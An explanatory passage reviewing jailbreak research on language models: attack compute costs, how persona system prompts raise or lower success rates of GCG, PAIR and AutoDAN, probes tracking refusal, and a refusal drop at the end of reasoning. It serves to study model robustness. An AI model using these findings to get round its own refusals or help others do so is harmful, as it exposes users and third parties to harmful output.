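ASR can also hide differences between attacks when it is high. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation needed to reach a 50% chance of a harmful reply. Three attacks reached an ASR of 100% on the base version of Tülu 3 within ten steps, but GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach the 50% point, while PAIR needed only 11.2 trillion. Forecasting how much computation an attack needs would be more informative here than forecasting whether it succeeds.

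### The same attack after a different system prompt

Ordinary instructions can change a model's resistance to attacks as much as robustness training does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built attack prompts against seven models in their default settings, then replayed them with system prompts that gave the model one of five personalities. None of these system prompts concerned safety, and the models refused every harmful request in every setting when no jailbreak was used.

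One attack's success rate (ASR) on Llama-2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. The same description raised PAIR's ASR by only 4 points and did not raise AutoDAN's. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing the personality could lower AutoDAN's ASR from 54% to 2%. That drop may have occurred only because the replayed prompts were fragile, but fragility can't explain the first attack's rise to 58%.

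Park and colleagues stress that at least one personality raised the ASR in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, but about that many would be expected by chance. If the default and the five personalities differed only by chance, the default would have the highest ASR about one time in six, so some personality would beat it in about 17 or 18 of the 21. The evidence that personality affects the ASR is the size of the largest changes. Everyday role prompts also had large effects. On Llama-2 13B, where the default ASR was 14%, a philosophy tutor prompt raised it by 50 points and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

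They also looked for an internal measure that follows these changes. In Llama-2 13B, they trained a probe on the last input token to separate successful from failed jailbreaks, using 50 requests in each of six settings. Its AUC was 0.97 to 0.98, and its average reading in each setting correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate there. That correlation is calculated from only six points, and it is nearly guaranteed because a probe that predicts individual successes well in these settings will have higher average readings where more jailbreaks succeed.

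The better test used the everyday role prompts, which the probe had not been trained on. The AUC fell to 0.89 and the correlation to 0.61, so the probe's reading accounted for about 37% of the variation in ASR, down from 88%. Some of the signal carried over to new contexts, but every test used the same attack. Park and colleagues do not claim that the direction causes the changes, and they suspect that the probe partly learned features of the prompt collections.

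A refusal direction or harm score measured in a model's default setting describes that setting, so developers who want to predict which attacks will work on a tutoring product would have to measure the model with the tutor's instructions in place, and measure it again when the instructions change. The location of a refusal circuit may be even less useful for prediction. He et al. found the same important attention heads in Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B, yet the same attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2 in its default setting and 96% of the time on Vicuna.

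Reasoning models add their own context as they think. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning of several partly aligned models, and found that the refusal score dropped sharply at the tokens that end the thinking. Removing the attention heads responsible raised the score at those tokens and brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models, so the drop does affect the answer. A reading taken at the end of the user's prompt would have missed this drop.
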